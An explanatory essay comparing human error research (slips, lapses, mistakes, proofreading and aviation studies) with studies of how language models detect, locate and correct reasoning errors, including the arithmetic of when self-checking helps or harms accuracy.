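# Why finding one's own errors is harder than fixing them, for humans and language models

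## Detecting, locating and correcting an error

A writer reads through her draft twice and both times misses that she typed "casual" where she meant "causal". When a colleague underlines the word, she corrects it in a second. She had the right word in mind even as she typed the wrong one, so her difficulty was in finding the error.

Speakers can also miss their own errors. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examines roughly 1,000 recorded errors of everyday life. In one, a speaker telling a story about water skiing said that another car, instead of another boat, had almost hit the skier. A listener interrupted to point out the mistake, but the speaker doubted the correction until a second listener agreed.

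Language models have a similar weakness. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which relies here on earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, models can repair an error once someone tells them where it is but cannot reliably find it themselves.

People may miss their own errors for several reasons. A writer knows what she meant, which may keep her from reading what is on the page. Her own text is familiar and reads smoothly, and she may judge it more kindly than a stranger's. She also checks it with the same knowledge that produced the error, and if part of her mind does register that something is wrong, she may never become aware of it. Whether any of these explanations apply to language models depends partly on the kind of error and on whether the model fails to detect, locate or correct it.

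### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Norman defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. In one slip he collected, someone typing a note to students about when they could meet was thinking about a lunch appointment and typed "can we eat" instead of "can we meet". Norman also counted forgotten steps as slips, such as leaving the water out of a coffee maker. He excluded errors in choosing a goal or reaching a decision.

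The psychologist James Reason later gave forgetting its own category. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) uses Reason's 1990 scheme and ties each category to a stage of acting. A mistake arises in planning. The person does what she intended, but the intention, plan or belief behind the action was faulty. A lapse arises while the plan is held in memory, when the person forgets or leaves out an intended action. A slip arises in execution, when the action departs from a sound intention.

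*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) gives medical examples of three kinds of error. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake.

A reader can't tell from the prescription alone which kind of error it contains. "5 milligrams" is a slip if the physician meant to write 0.5 and a mistake if she believed 5 was the right dose. If it was a slip, she could catch it by comparing the prescription with the dose she had in mind, but if it was a mistake, the two would match. This is why, as Blavier and colleagues note, people mostly notice slips and mistakes in different ways. Circling the "5" is enough help for a physician who slipped, while one who was mistaken needs someone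 to tell her the correct dose.

The categories can also overlap in one piece of work, as when a person slips while carrying out a bad plan. Reason's 1990 definition of slips and lapses, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course quotes, applies "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate".

### Detection, localization and correction

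Suppose a shop has 6 boxes of 17 pens and 40 loose pens, and somebody works out the total in two steps: 6 × 17 = 112, then 112 + 40 = 152. The right answer is 142.

Detecting an error means recognising that this particular piece of work contains one, even without knowing what it is. Blavier and colleagues adopt a definition from Zapf and Reason, in which a person detects an error by realising that one has occurred, whether or not she knows its nature or cause. In an example from Norman's collection, one person saw another cutting threads with a special pair of hair scissors and cried out that it was "a hair comb". The person cutting put the scissors away, and later described a vague feeling that something was wrong, without any idea what.

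Localization means saying where the error is, which in a chain of steps is usually the first wrong step. In the pen sum, that step is the multiplication, because the addition after it is done correctly but uses the wrong number. Research on human error has a related concept, identification, which means knowing what the error is. Sellen and Norman placed it between detection and recovery.

Correcting an error means producing a right version. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines the three tasks for models. In detection, the model judges whether a worked solution to a problem is correct. In location, it is given a wrong solution and names the step where the first error occurs. In correction, it is given a wrong solution, and optionally the error's location, and produces one that ends in the right answer. An error can be corrected without being located. Someone who doubts an answer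 of 152 can redo the sum from scratch, and may get 142 without learning that the mistake was in the multiplication. A successful correction therefore doesn't prove that anyone located the error, and someone may have detected an error even if the correction failed.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An ordinary model can't go back and change what it has written. If it writes "112" by mistake, it can only add text afterward, such as "wait, that should be 102". *Reviser* (2026) describes an exception, a model that writes by moving a cursor and can delete text.

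When a language model's output is drawn at random from its probabilities, it can contain an error roughly like a typing slip. If the model gives the correct answer, 102, a probability of 90 percent and gives 112 a probability of 3 percent, the draw will occasionally land on 112. If the model gives 112 the highest probability, the error looks more like a mistake than a slip. The parallel is loose because a model has no recorded intention apart from its text and internal numbers.

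A language model's hidden states are long lists of numbers that it computes at each position in the text. They represent what the model has processed so far, and the model derives the next token's probabilities from them. Researchers can record hidden states and study them separately from the words the model writes.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the natural logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign, and raises e to the result:

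perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4, as though the model had faced four equally likely options at every step. The perplexity is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model because it consists largely of tokens the model rated as likely.

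A chat reaches the model as one continuous text. Special markers assign each stretch to a role, usually the user's or the model's, and anyone who controls the text can also set the markers. A developer can therefore write half an answer in the model's turn and let the model continue it. Text that someone else puts in the model's turn is called a prefill.

Experimenters can use prefills to plant errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, and a separate model alters them, for example by turning "1.5" into "15" or a multiplication sign into a division sign. The first model then continues from the altered text within the same turn, as a single uninterrupted utterance. An error planted this way is an injected error, while one that the model generated itself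 is an own error, or on-policy error. *Reviser* uses about the smallest injected error possible, one extra token at the cursor, as if the model had just typed it. The experimenters then compute the probability that the next action is a deletion.

When experimenters inject errors, they know where each one is and can present the same wrong claim under different role labels, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* does. But an injected error may be easier for a model to detect than one of its own. If the model would rarely have written the injected number, it gives that number a low probability, whereas it usually gave its own wrong number a high one. Results for one kind of error may therefore not hold for the other.

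### What a round of checking gains and loses

Suppose that a person or a model answers a set of questions, checks every answer, and rewrites only the answers that the check flags as wrong. Five quantities fix the outcome:

- a, the initial accuracy, is the share of answers that are right before the check.
- h, the hit rate, is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags.
- c is the chance that rewriting a flagged wrong answer makes it right.
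- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of right answers that the checker flags.
- b is the chance that rewriting a flagged right answer spoils it.

A wrong answer becomes right only if the checker flags it and the rewriting succeeds. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so the gain is (1 − a)·h·c. A right answer becomes wrong only if the checker flags it and the rewriting spoils it, so the loss is a·f·b. Hence

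net change in accuracy = (1 − a)·h·c − a·f·b

In a hypothetical example, a checker catches half of the wrong answers (h = 0.5) and wrongly flags a fifth of the right ones (f = 0.2). Rewriting corrects four-fifths of the flagged wrong answers (c = 0.8) and spoils half of the flagged right ones (b = 0.5). The following counts are for 1,000 answers.

| | 80% right at first | 95% right at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
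| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 100 | 25 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 80 | 20 |
| Right answers | 800 | 950 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 | 190 |
| Right answers spoiled | 80 | 95 |
| Net change | 0 | −75 |

At an initial accuracy of 0.8, the gain and the loss are both 0.08, so accuracy does not change. At 0.95, the same checking and rewriting lower accuracy by 0.075. The checker is just as good as before, but there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to flag by mistake, and 190 of its 215 flags are false alarms. Each percentage point of false-alarm rate therefore reduces accuracy more when errors are rarer.

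*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses this as a break-even condition. Checking raises accuracy only if h·c is more than a/(1 − a) times f·b. That multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75 percent, 4 at 80 percent and 19 at 95 percent. With everything else unchanged, the false-alarm rate of the checker in the table would have to fall from 20 percent to about 4 percent for it to break even at 95 percent accuracy. At that accuracy, even a procedure that repaired every wrong answer would do net harm if it spoiled more than one right answer in 19. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula in different notation and notes that when a model makes almost no errors, checking has almost nothing to gain and can only lower accuracy.

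The two columns hold the four rates fixed to simplify the arithmetic, but the rates may differ in practice. Reitich treats such rates as measurements of a particular procedure on a particular set of tasks, not as constants of a model. A more accurate model might raise fewer false alarms, but its remaining errors might also be the hardest to detect.

Often an experimenter cannot observe the flags, because the model rewrites its answer without first giving a verdict. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) therefore uses two rates that can be calculated from the answers before and after revision. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the model leaves unflagged answers alone, these equal h·c and f·b. Accuracy before and after revision is less informative than these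 rates, because an unchanged score can mean either that the model altered nothing or that, as in the first column of the table, it corrected 80 answers and ruined 80 others. A test that contains only wrong work cannot measure the harm rate. *The Self-Correction Illusion* includes only wrong steps, so it could not measure how often relabelling a correct step leads to a needless correction.

The formula also makes precise the claim that finding errors is harder than fixing them. If the procedure in the table had a perfect detector (h = 1 and f = 0) and the same rewriting, the net change at an initial accuracy of 0.8 would rise from zero to 0.16. If it instead kept the original detector but had perfect rewriting, which repairs every flagged error and never spoils a right answer, the net change would be 0.10. In general, a perfect detector yields a net change of (1 − a)·c and perfect rewriting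 yields (1 − a)·h, so perfecting detection raises accuracy more whenever h is smaller than c.

The size of c depends on what comes with the flag. Polat and colleagues' checker compares a model's chemical claims with reference databases and supplies the correct value when a claim fails. With only a flag, the model has to try again using what it has already learned, and if it never learned the fact, its chance of getting the answer right on the second try is close to zero. The same is true of people. For the writer who typed "casual", c is practically 1. If she had written a wrong date because she believed it, she would have known from her colleague's underlining that something was wrong, but she would have had to look up the correct date.

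## Measurements of finding and fixing, in people and models

Ordinary proofreading can't show whether people are worse at finding errors than at fixing them, because an error left in the text may be one the proofreader missed or one she noticed but didn't know how to fix. To separate the two abilities, an experimenter has to point out errors to people and test whether they can fix them.

### Proofreading with and without the errors marked

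Hacker et al. (1994), in *Text Revision*, had participants try to detect spelling, grammar and meaning errors in a text in one session, then try to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises in a second. The experimenters sorted the errors by whether each participant had detected them and could correct them. For grammar and meaning, knowing the correction was necessary but not sufficient for detecting an error, so people missed errors they could correct. For spelling, knowing the correction may also have been sufficient.

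A second experiment used questions to change how people read. One group answered questions about the text's meaning, another answered questions about its surface features, and a third answered none. Both groups that answered questions detected nearly twice as many meaning errors as the third group, but the questions made no difference to how many spelling or grammar errors people detected. Readers could therefore have detected many of the meaning errors they missed.

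Plumb et al. (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, asked whether people leave errors in a text because they lack the knowledge to correct them or because they fail to use it. High school and college students tried to correct errors planted in two texts, and at both ages the biggest obstacle was failing to detect the errors. Plumb et al. suggest that the students may have had few strategies for finding errors, little motivation, or a wrong idea of the task.

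The most detailed figures come from *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015). Shafto gave 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 four passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight meaning errors, such as "moon" in place of "sun". In two of the passages, bold italics showed where the errors were, and participants only had to correct them. In the other two, they also had to find the errors. They had seven minutes for each passage.

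| Type of error | Put right when unmarked | Put right when marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | 76% | 92% |
| Grammar | 63% | 82% |
| Meaning | 39% | 76% |

Marking the errors helped most when the errors were in meaning. A reader can spot a misspelling from the word alone, but can recognise a wrong word that is spelled correctly only from the words around it.

Shafto also compared failures to find errors with failures to fix them. People missed 39 percent of the unmarked errors and gave a wrong correction for 7 percent of the marked ones. The 7 percent seems to leave out marked errors that people didn't try to correct, since they corrected only 83 percent of the marked errors. Even if every marked error that stayed wrong is counted, the failure rate is 17 percent, less than half the rate at which people missed unmarked errors. Of the errors in the unmarked passages, people found about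 61 percent and corrected about 59 percent, so they corrected nearly all the errors they found.

These scores cover only real errors, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The experimenter also planted the errors, so readers were not checking their own work. *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) examines people's own errors. Participants solving two statistical problems detected 25 of their 56 errors, or 45 percent. Ten people received instructions to check their work after each substep, which eliminated nine errors. They tended to follow the instructions routinely or without going into detail. The study is small, but its detection rate is no better than the rates for planted errors.

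### When correction is the harder half

Correcting an error can be harder than detecting it when a person can tell that something is wrong but can't recall what is right. Someone may be sure that "rythym" is misspelled because it looks wrong, but still be unable to correct it, because that requires recalling every letter of "rhythm" in order.

Ageing seems to affect finding and fixing errors differently. Shafto describes a pattern in earlier research that older adults understand language about as well as young adults but have more trouble producing it, for example when searching for a word. In several of the studies she cites, older adults detected misspellings at least as well as young adults but were worse at correcting them and at spelling words.

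Her own results for spelling fit this pattern. The older group missed about as many spelling errors as the young group but made more wrong corrections. The older group was worse at both detecting and correcting grammar and meaning errors.

This difference between age groups doesn't change which task was harder. Both groups missed more errors than they miscorrected for all three types of error, including spelling errors among older adults. The difference also depends on whether one adjusts for vocabulary. The older participants knew more words, with an average score of 21 out of 25 against 17 for the young. When Shafto adjusted for this, the older group's disadvantage was about as reliable in detection as in correction, and the special pattern for spelling was no longer statistically significant.

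The same thing can happen outside spelling whenever an answer is easy to rule out. A reader can reject 6 × 17 = 113 without doing the multiplication, because six times a whole number is always even. Someone may also know that Mozart didn't die in 1891 but have forgotten that he died in 1791.

Grammar errors rarely work like this. One of Shafto's passages, describing snow on a mountain, contains the error "it plaster itself". A reader notices the error because she expects "plasters", which is also the correction. This may be why Hacker et al. found that people who detected a grammar error also knew how to correct it.

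### The first measurements on language models

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on language models in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 traces, or step-by-step solutions, from Google's PaLM 2 model. The traces covered five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that change places, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets in the right order.

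For four of the tasks, people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each trace. At least three people judged every trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the bracket task, a program did most of the marking.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.87 percent overall when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step. GPT-3.5-Turbo never exceeded 15 percent overall. Scores varied greatly between tasks. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing before each verdict, it judged 91 percent of the traces on moving objects correctly, but only 10 percent of those on logical deduction.

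When asked about every step separately, models more often reported a mistake in a trace that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra question is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, it will find no mistakes in a correct 20-step solution only 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

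To test correction, Tyen and colleagues returned to PaLM 2 and the traces it had generated. They cut each trace off just before the first wrong step and had the model rewrite that step, with up to eight attempts to produce a different one. The model then completed the solution. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen step.

The table shows PaLM 2's results. The first column gives its best score, across prompting methods, for locating the first mistake or recognising there was none. The other two columns give the share of wrong answers that became right.

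| Task | Mistake located | Repaired from the true location | Repaired from a random location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word sorting | 16% | 24% | 12% |
| Moving objects | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 38% | 37% | 22% |
| Arithmetic | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Brackets | 18% | 18% | 5% |

Given the true location of a mistake, PaLM 2 made 1.7 to 3.5 times as many repairs as it did given a random location. But the paper's title claims more than that. Even with the true location, PaLM 2 failed to repair between 56 and 82 percent of its wrong answers, and on most tasks it located mistakes about as often as it repaired them. The percentages in the first column aren't strictly comparable with the others, since they include traces without mistakes, and a repair counts only if every later step also leads to the right answer. Still, they don't show that PaLM 2 corrects errors well and only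 fails to find them.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call the result of giving a model the true location of its error "perhaps unsurprising". Once someone removes the wrong step and everything after it, the model only has to continue a correct solution, which takes the same ability as writing one from the start. On this reading, the experiment shows that a model that went wrong once may get the solution right on another try. By contrast, the writer who sees "casual" underlined replaces a word she now knows is wrong.

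The procedure also made some right answers wrong, up to 11 percent of them on the worst task. A trace can contain a mistake and still end correctly. In one word-sorting trace, PaLM 2 leaves "hypochlorite" out of its list at the fourth step but puts it in the right place in the final answer. Rewriting the trace from the fourth step could make the correct answer wrong. For the task on moving objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise an initial accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower one of 99 percent to 92.8 percent.

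An imperfect error locator can still be useful. In simulations, the gains exceeded the losses on most tasks once the locator was right 60 to 70 percent of the time. A small model was trained to find mistakes in four of the five tasks and tested on the fifth, with each task held out in turn. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five held-out tasks, but its best score was only 38 percent.

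PaLM 2 wrote all the traces, so the other four models, including GPT-4, were looking for another model's errors, and the 52.87 percent does not measure self-checking. PaLM 2 was checking its own work. Its best overall score was about 25 percent, but Tyen and colleagues warn that this score is probably biased because they chose mostly traces that PaLM 2 got wrong. The self-correction blind spot suggests that it can matter whose error a model is checking.

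*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, examined the whole process of self-correction without outside feedback. According to a summary by Tyen and colleagues, asking models to review their own reasoning often turned right answers into wrong ones and lowered accuracy overall, although such reviews could improve style and quality.

Huang and colleagues also explained why some earlier methods had seemed to work. Two of them, Reflexion and RCI, used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. The model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, because the software compares each answer with the key and stops the process when they match. In the formula for a round of checking, using the key sets the hit rate to 1 and the false-alarm rate to 0. The improvement then comes from retrying questions whose previous answers are known to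 be wrong.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Models may fail to locate an error because they can't solve the problem themselves. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this by showing models a correct solution next to the wrong one and asking for the first wrong step. The wrong solutions came from two collections, one of grade-school word problems and one of harder mathematics.

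Giving GPT-4o the correct solution raised its accuracy at locating errors only from 54 to 64 percent on the grade-school problems and from 39 to 44 percent on the harder ones. Random guessing would have scored 18 and 10 percent. Whether a model could solve a problem was also only weakly related to whether it located the error in someone else's solution.

The task is difficult partly because the model has to match two solutions that take different routes. In one example, the wrong solution takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the correct one takes three steps without an unknown. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the wrong solution, using the correct one as a guide but keeping the original method. When the models could compare against this version, GPT-4o reached 49 percent on the harder problems, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, went from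 40 to 48 percent.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, got worse with this help. On the grade-school problems, its score fell from 45 percent with no help to 30 percent with the correct solution and 19 percent with the rewritten one. When it rewrote a solution, it often left the first error in place and added false steps later to make the final answer match. In one such case, it solved the step in question correctly when it was given the problem on its own.

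Like the readers in Hacker et al., these models could have the knowledge to correct an error and still not find it. But every solution in the test was wrong, and the models had that information, so the scores measure localization but not detection.

Li measured how well three older models detected their own errors, and the results don't fit a simple rule. The models solved 500 grade-school problems, then judged and tried to correct the solutions they had got wrong.

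| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek detected far more errors than they corrected, the opposite of the usual pattern. However, Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so the results can't show whether GPT-3.5 could distinguish wrong answers from right ones or tended to label its answers wrong regardless.

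Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected. The scores come from separate prompts, and the model may have corrected some solutions just by solving the problems again.

Each hint was the model's own guess of the error's location, so the last column doesn't show the effect of giving the model the true location. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's rate went up, though with only 30 errors that change could be chance. A wrong hint may have hurt the other two models by directing them to a correct step.

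Models may locate errors better if they write more orderly solutions. Samanta and colleagues had eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write one step at a time and stop after each. When a final answer was wrong, software with the answer key alerted the model. The model then named the first wrong step, the software deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

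The method works only if the remaining text is free of errors. This was true in 60 to 80 percent of cases when the models wrote in separate steps, and in 30 to 45 percent when they wrote continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage. In continuous text, they tended to quote a passage after the first error, which left that error in place. Restarting from error-free text was two to four times as likely to produce a correct answer.

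The 60 to 80 percent includes cases in which the model pointed to a step before the first error, since the text up to that point is also sound, so it isn't an accuracy score like GPT-4's 52.87 percent. The model's choice was checked against a panel of three other language models, which all agreed on the first wrong step only 51 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the experimenters used the earliest step that any of them named. These figures are more useful for comparing the two ways of writing than for judging how good either is.

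Without the answer key, most of the benefit disappeared. The models flagged 68 percent of their wrong answers but also 33 percent of their right ones. Over repeated rounds, they made 10.9 percent of the right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2 percent of the wrong ones. Requiring all nine checks to agree before any revision cut the share of right answers flagged to about 5 percent, but the share of wrong answers flagged fell to 35 percent. The models still made a larger share of right answers wrong than they fixed of wrong ones.

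With one safeguard, self-correction produced a small net gain. Samanta and colleagues restored the original answer when a model judged its answer wrong but couldn't name a wrong step, or when it was still revising after the maximum number of rounds. A model's failure to locate an error was thus useful evidence that there was no error.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested newer models on much harder material. The June 2026 test used 21 AI-written proofs of research-level results, 11 valid and 10 flawed. A checker got credit for a flawed proof only if it rejected the proof and identified a faulty step. All methods in the table used versions of GPT-5.4, and the counts are averages over three runs.

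| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Judging one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Writing out each step in full | 8 | 10 | 18 |

In the last method, the model splits the proof into small steps and tries to expand each into a more detailed argument. It must list which statements come from the proof and which from outside, and support every outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation. It may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific error, which it then re-examines. It accepts the proof only when it has verified every step.

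This method caught one flawed proof that the sentence-by-sentence method missed, but it rejected one more valid proof than that method did. Sun attributes this method's three false rejections to conventions that the proofs left unstated. Two of these proofs divided by numbers that the stated definition allows to be zero, but that experts in the field assume are positive.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects the model had learned from online discussions of these problems, which come from a public challenge.

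In 2023, the best model located the first mistake in only about half of a set of simple puzzles. By mid-2026, a leading model could find the faulty step in all or nearly all of a small set of flawed research proofs. The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but models can clearly find errors now. Most of the remaining mistakes in Sun's test are false alarms. It is less certain whether finding is still harder than fixing, because Sun didn't ask the models to repair the flawed proofs. The proofs also came from several AI systems, so the test doesn't isolate how well a model checks its own work.

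### Choosing a good answer and finding a fault

Some people are surprised that detection is the weak point, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many attempts, but confirming that 89 × 97 is a solution takes one multiplication.

That works because the answer comes with a short test of its own correctness, which most reasoning lacks. To check the step 6 × 17 = 112 properly, a person has to redo the multiplication, which is as much work as doing it the first time. In a long solution, she has to check every step this way without marking a correct step as wrong.

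Language models do have a measurable advantage in checking, but it concerns a different task. Song and colleagues gave it a formal definition in 2024 under the name generation-verification gap. It is the improvement in the average quality of a model's answers when one filters or reweights them by the model's own judgements. In the simplest case, where the model either passes or rejects each answer,

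gap = accuracy of the answers that pass − accuracy of all answers

Suppose that each attempt at a question has a probability p of being right, and that somebody keeps drawing new attempts until one passes the check. With a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, right answers pass at the rate p(1 − f) and wrong answers at the rate (1 − p)(1 − h). Hence

accuracy after filtering = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

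This is higher than p whenever h is greater than f, so any checker that flags wrong answers more often than right ones will produce a positive gap, even if it misses most errors.

The checker in the earlier example, which caught half the wrong answers and flagged a fifth of the right ones, shows how different the two uses can be.

| | 80% right at first | 95% right at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After rewriting the flagged answers | 80% | 87.5% |
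| After drawing new answers until one passes | 86.5% | 96.8% |

False alarms do less damage when a new attempt replaces the flagged answer than when the flagged answer is rewritten. In the example, rewriting turned half of the right answers that the checker flagged into wrong ones. A new attempt has the usual 80 or 95 percent chance of being right, and the checker screens it too.

Choosing among several answers also requires less information than finding an error in a single one. Suppose five attempts at the pen sum give 142, 142, 152, 142 and 132. Someone can pick 142 because it is the most common answer, without knowing which step went wrong in the other two. If she has only the solution that ends in 152, she has to decide whether it is wrong with nothing to compare it to, and she has to go through the steps to locate the error.

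Repeated attempts can therefore look like self-correction even when nobody has found an error. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10 percent of its wrong solutions, but reached the right answer on 61 percent of them after up to three rounds of checking and solving again. Samanta and colleagues say their own method may also succeed partly because it gives the model more attempts.

A positive generation-verification gap is still useful because developers can train a model on the answers that its own checks select. But the gap exists only where the model's attempts differ in quality. If the model makes the same error in every attempt, there is no better answer to select, and the only way to improve is to find the error.

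## How people notice their own errors

The proofreaders and models in these experiments had been told to look for errors. In everyday life, people notice many errors without looking for them. For example, someone tastes her coffee and realises that she put salt in it. She can notice an error this way only if something reveals it, as the taste did here.

Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, studied nearly 600 errors that people had recorded in diaries, from slips of the hand to errors of judgement. She sorted the ways people noticed these errors into three broad categories. In action-based detection, people notice the error from the action itself. In outcome-based detection, they notice it from the result. In detection through a limiting function, they notice it because a constraint in the outside world stops them from going on.

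### Signals from the action, the outcome and the world

A typist often knows she has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen, because the movement felt wrong. The signal can also be something she sees or hears, and it usually arrives during the action or just after it. Sometimes it comes earlier. In experiments described by Blavier and colleagues, people had to choose quickly between responses, and the muscles for the wrong response sometimes slightly tensed before the person gave the right one. In several studies, these abandoned errors were ten times as common as completed ones.

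A person can notice an error from the action only if she has some feedback, has a sense of what she meant to do, and is paying attention. Someone who wants coffee but makes tea out of habit may carry out every step smoothly and notice the error only when her attention returns to what she wanted. An onlooker would usually see nothing wrong, because making tea is a sensible thing to do.

Action-based detection doesn't work for mistakes, because the action matches the intention. A cook who believes a soup needs a tablespoon of salt when it needs a teaspoon notices nothing wrong as she adds the salt, but she can discover the mistake when she tastes the soup.

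According to Sellen, people can notice an error from its outcome only if four conditions are met. They must expect a particular result, the actual result must be perceptible, they must be watching closely enough to perceive it, and they must connect the surprise with something they did. Any of these can be missing. Someone cooking a dish for the first time may not know how it should taste. An email to the wrong address looks the same on the sender's screen as one to the right address. A cook who oversalts her soup may notice that it is too salty but blame the stock.

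The outcome also arrives later than the signal from the action, and it often doesn't show which step went wrong. A flat cake could result from a cold oven or old baking powder. People who know which errors they tend to make can notice them without being surprised by the result. In January, many people check the date they have just written because they know they are likely to have put last year's.

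A limiting function requires less of the person. Someone who tries her office key in her front door doesn't need to monitor anything, because the door stays shut. The signal comes as soon as she tries the next step, and it can reveal both slips and mistakes. People can still misread it. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, describes a first officer who tried to enter a restriction into the aircraft's flight management system, which rejected it. He tried again before discovering that he was using the wrong mode. Limiting functions also miss errors that leave the next step possible, such as putting salt in coffee.

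In Sellen's diary research, 75 people recorded their errors and how they noticed them. Alexander, citing Sellen's 1990 account, reports that outcomes revealed 39.5 percent of the errors, actions 11.2 percent and limiting functions 7.6 percent, while other people pointed out 15.6 percent. The remaining 26 percent were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people notice them differently, by remembering what they had forgotten. Without the lapses, outcomes revealed just over half of the errors.

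A diary can contain only errors that someone noticed, so these figures don't show how many errors people miss. The number may be large. In a 1962 study by Barker, which Alexander summarises, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. More than a third were doses the nurses had failed to give.

### Oneself, the environment and other people

Reason's 1990 scheme, as Blavier and colleagues summarise it, also has three ways of detecting errors, but it groups them by the source of the detection. People can notice an error by monitoring themselves, by picking up cues in the environment, or by being told by someone else.

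Action-based detection is a form of self-monitoring, limiting functions are part of the environment, and outcome-based detection involves both. The taste of the soup is a cue from outside, but it reveals an error only to someone who knows how the soup should taste. In *GEMS*, Johnson's lecture notes on Reason's model, self-monitoring includes everything from correcting one's posture to detecting errors in problem solving.

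Reason's scheme gives more prominence to error detection by other people, who notice different errors from the ones a person catches herself. Blavier and colleagues report work by Doireau and others in which observers detected about 30 percent of errors. They noticed mistakes more easily than slips, and did better if they were experts and saw the error as it happened. An observer doesn't know what the person intended, so she can overlook a slip that produces a sensible action. But she may not share the belief behind a mistake, which is why a newcomer can help operators who are holding on to a wrong diagnosis.

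In the same work, people recovered from up to 90 percent of the errors they detected themselves. This fits the proofreading results, in which people corrected nearly all the errors they found.

### Sudden recognition, suspicion and routine checks

People can also look for errors deliberately. Allwood compared this with spontaneous detection in a 1984 study that Alexander summarises. Sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistical problems and detected 69 percent of their errors. They caught 87 percent of the errors they made in carrying out a step, which resemble slips, but only 52 percent of the errors they made in choosing a method, which resemble mistakes.

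Most of this gap comes from sudden recognition. People suddenly realised that they had made, or might have made, a particular error in 64 percent of the slips but only 23 percent of the mistakes. A vaguer suspicion that a result looked strange led people to find 22 percent of the slips and 26 percent of the mistakes. Checks that people made without suspecting anything uncovered 2 percent of the slips and 5 percent of the mistakes. These figures may be low only because people rarely made such checks.

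Routine checks could matter more in a cockpit, because pilots have to check their instruments and settings regularly. Alexander studied 245 reports of errors on airline flights from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American system for reporting incidents. She classified 101 of the errors as lapses, 94 as mistakes and 49 as slips.

Among the errors whose reports showed who noticed them, air traffic controllers noticed 53 percent, the pilot who made the error 24 percent, another crew member 19 percent, and other ground staff the rest. These figures probably make pilots look worse at catching their own errors than they are. Pilots can avoid penalties for unintentional violations by filing a report, so they have a strong reason to report those that a controller has seen. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude and immediately corrects it usually has nothing to report.

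The following table shows how crews noticed 90 of their errors.

| How the crew noticed | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine check | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Check prompted by suspicion | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Outcome other than the aircraft's behaviour | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Aircraft's behaviour or display | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Limiting function | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Alarm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 36 | 37 |

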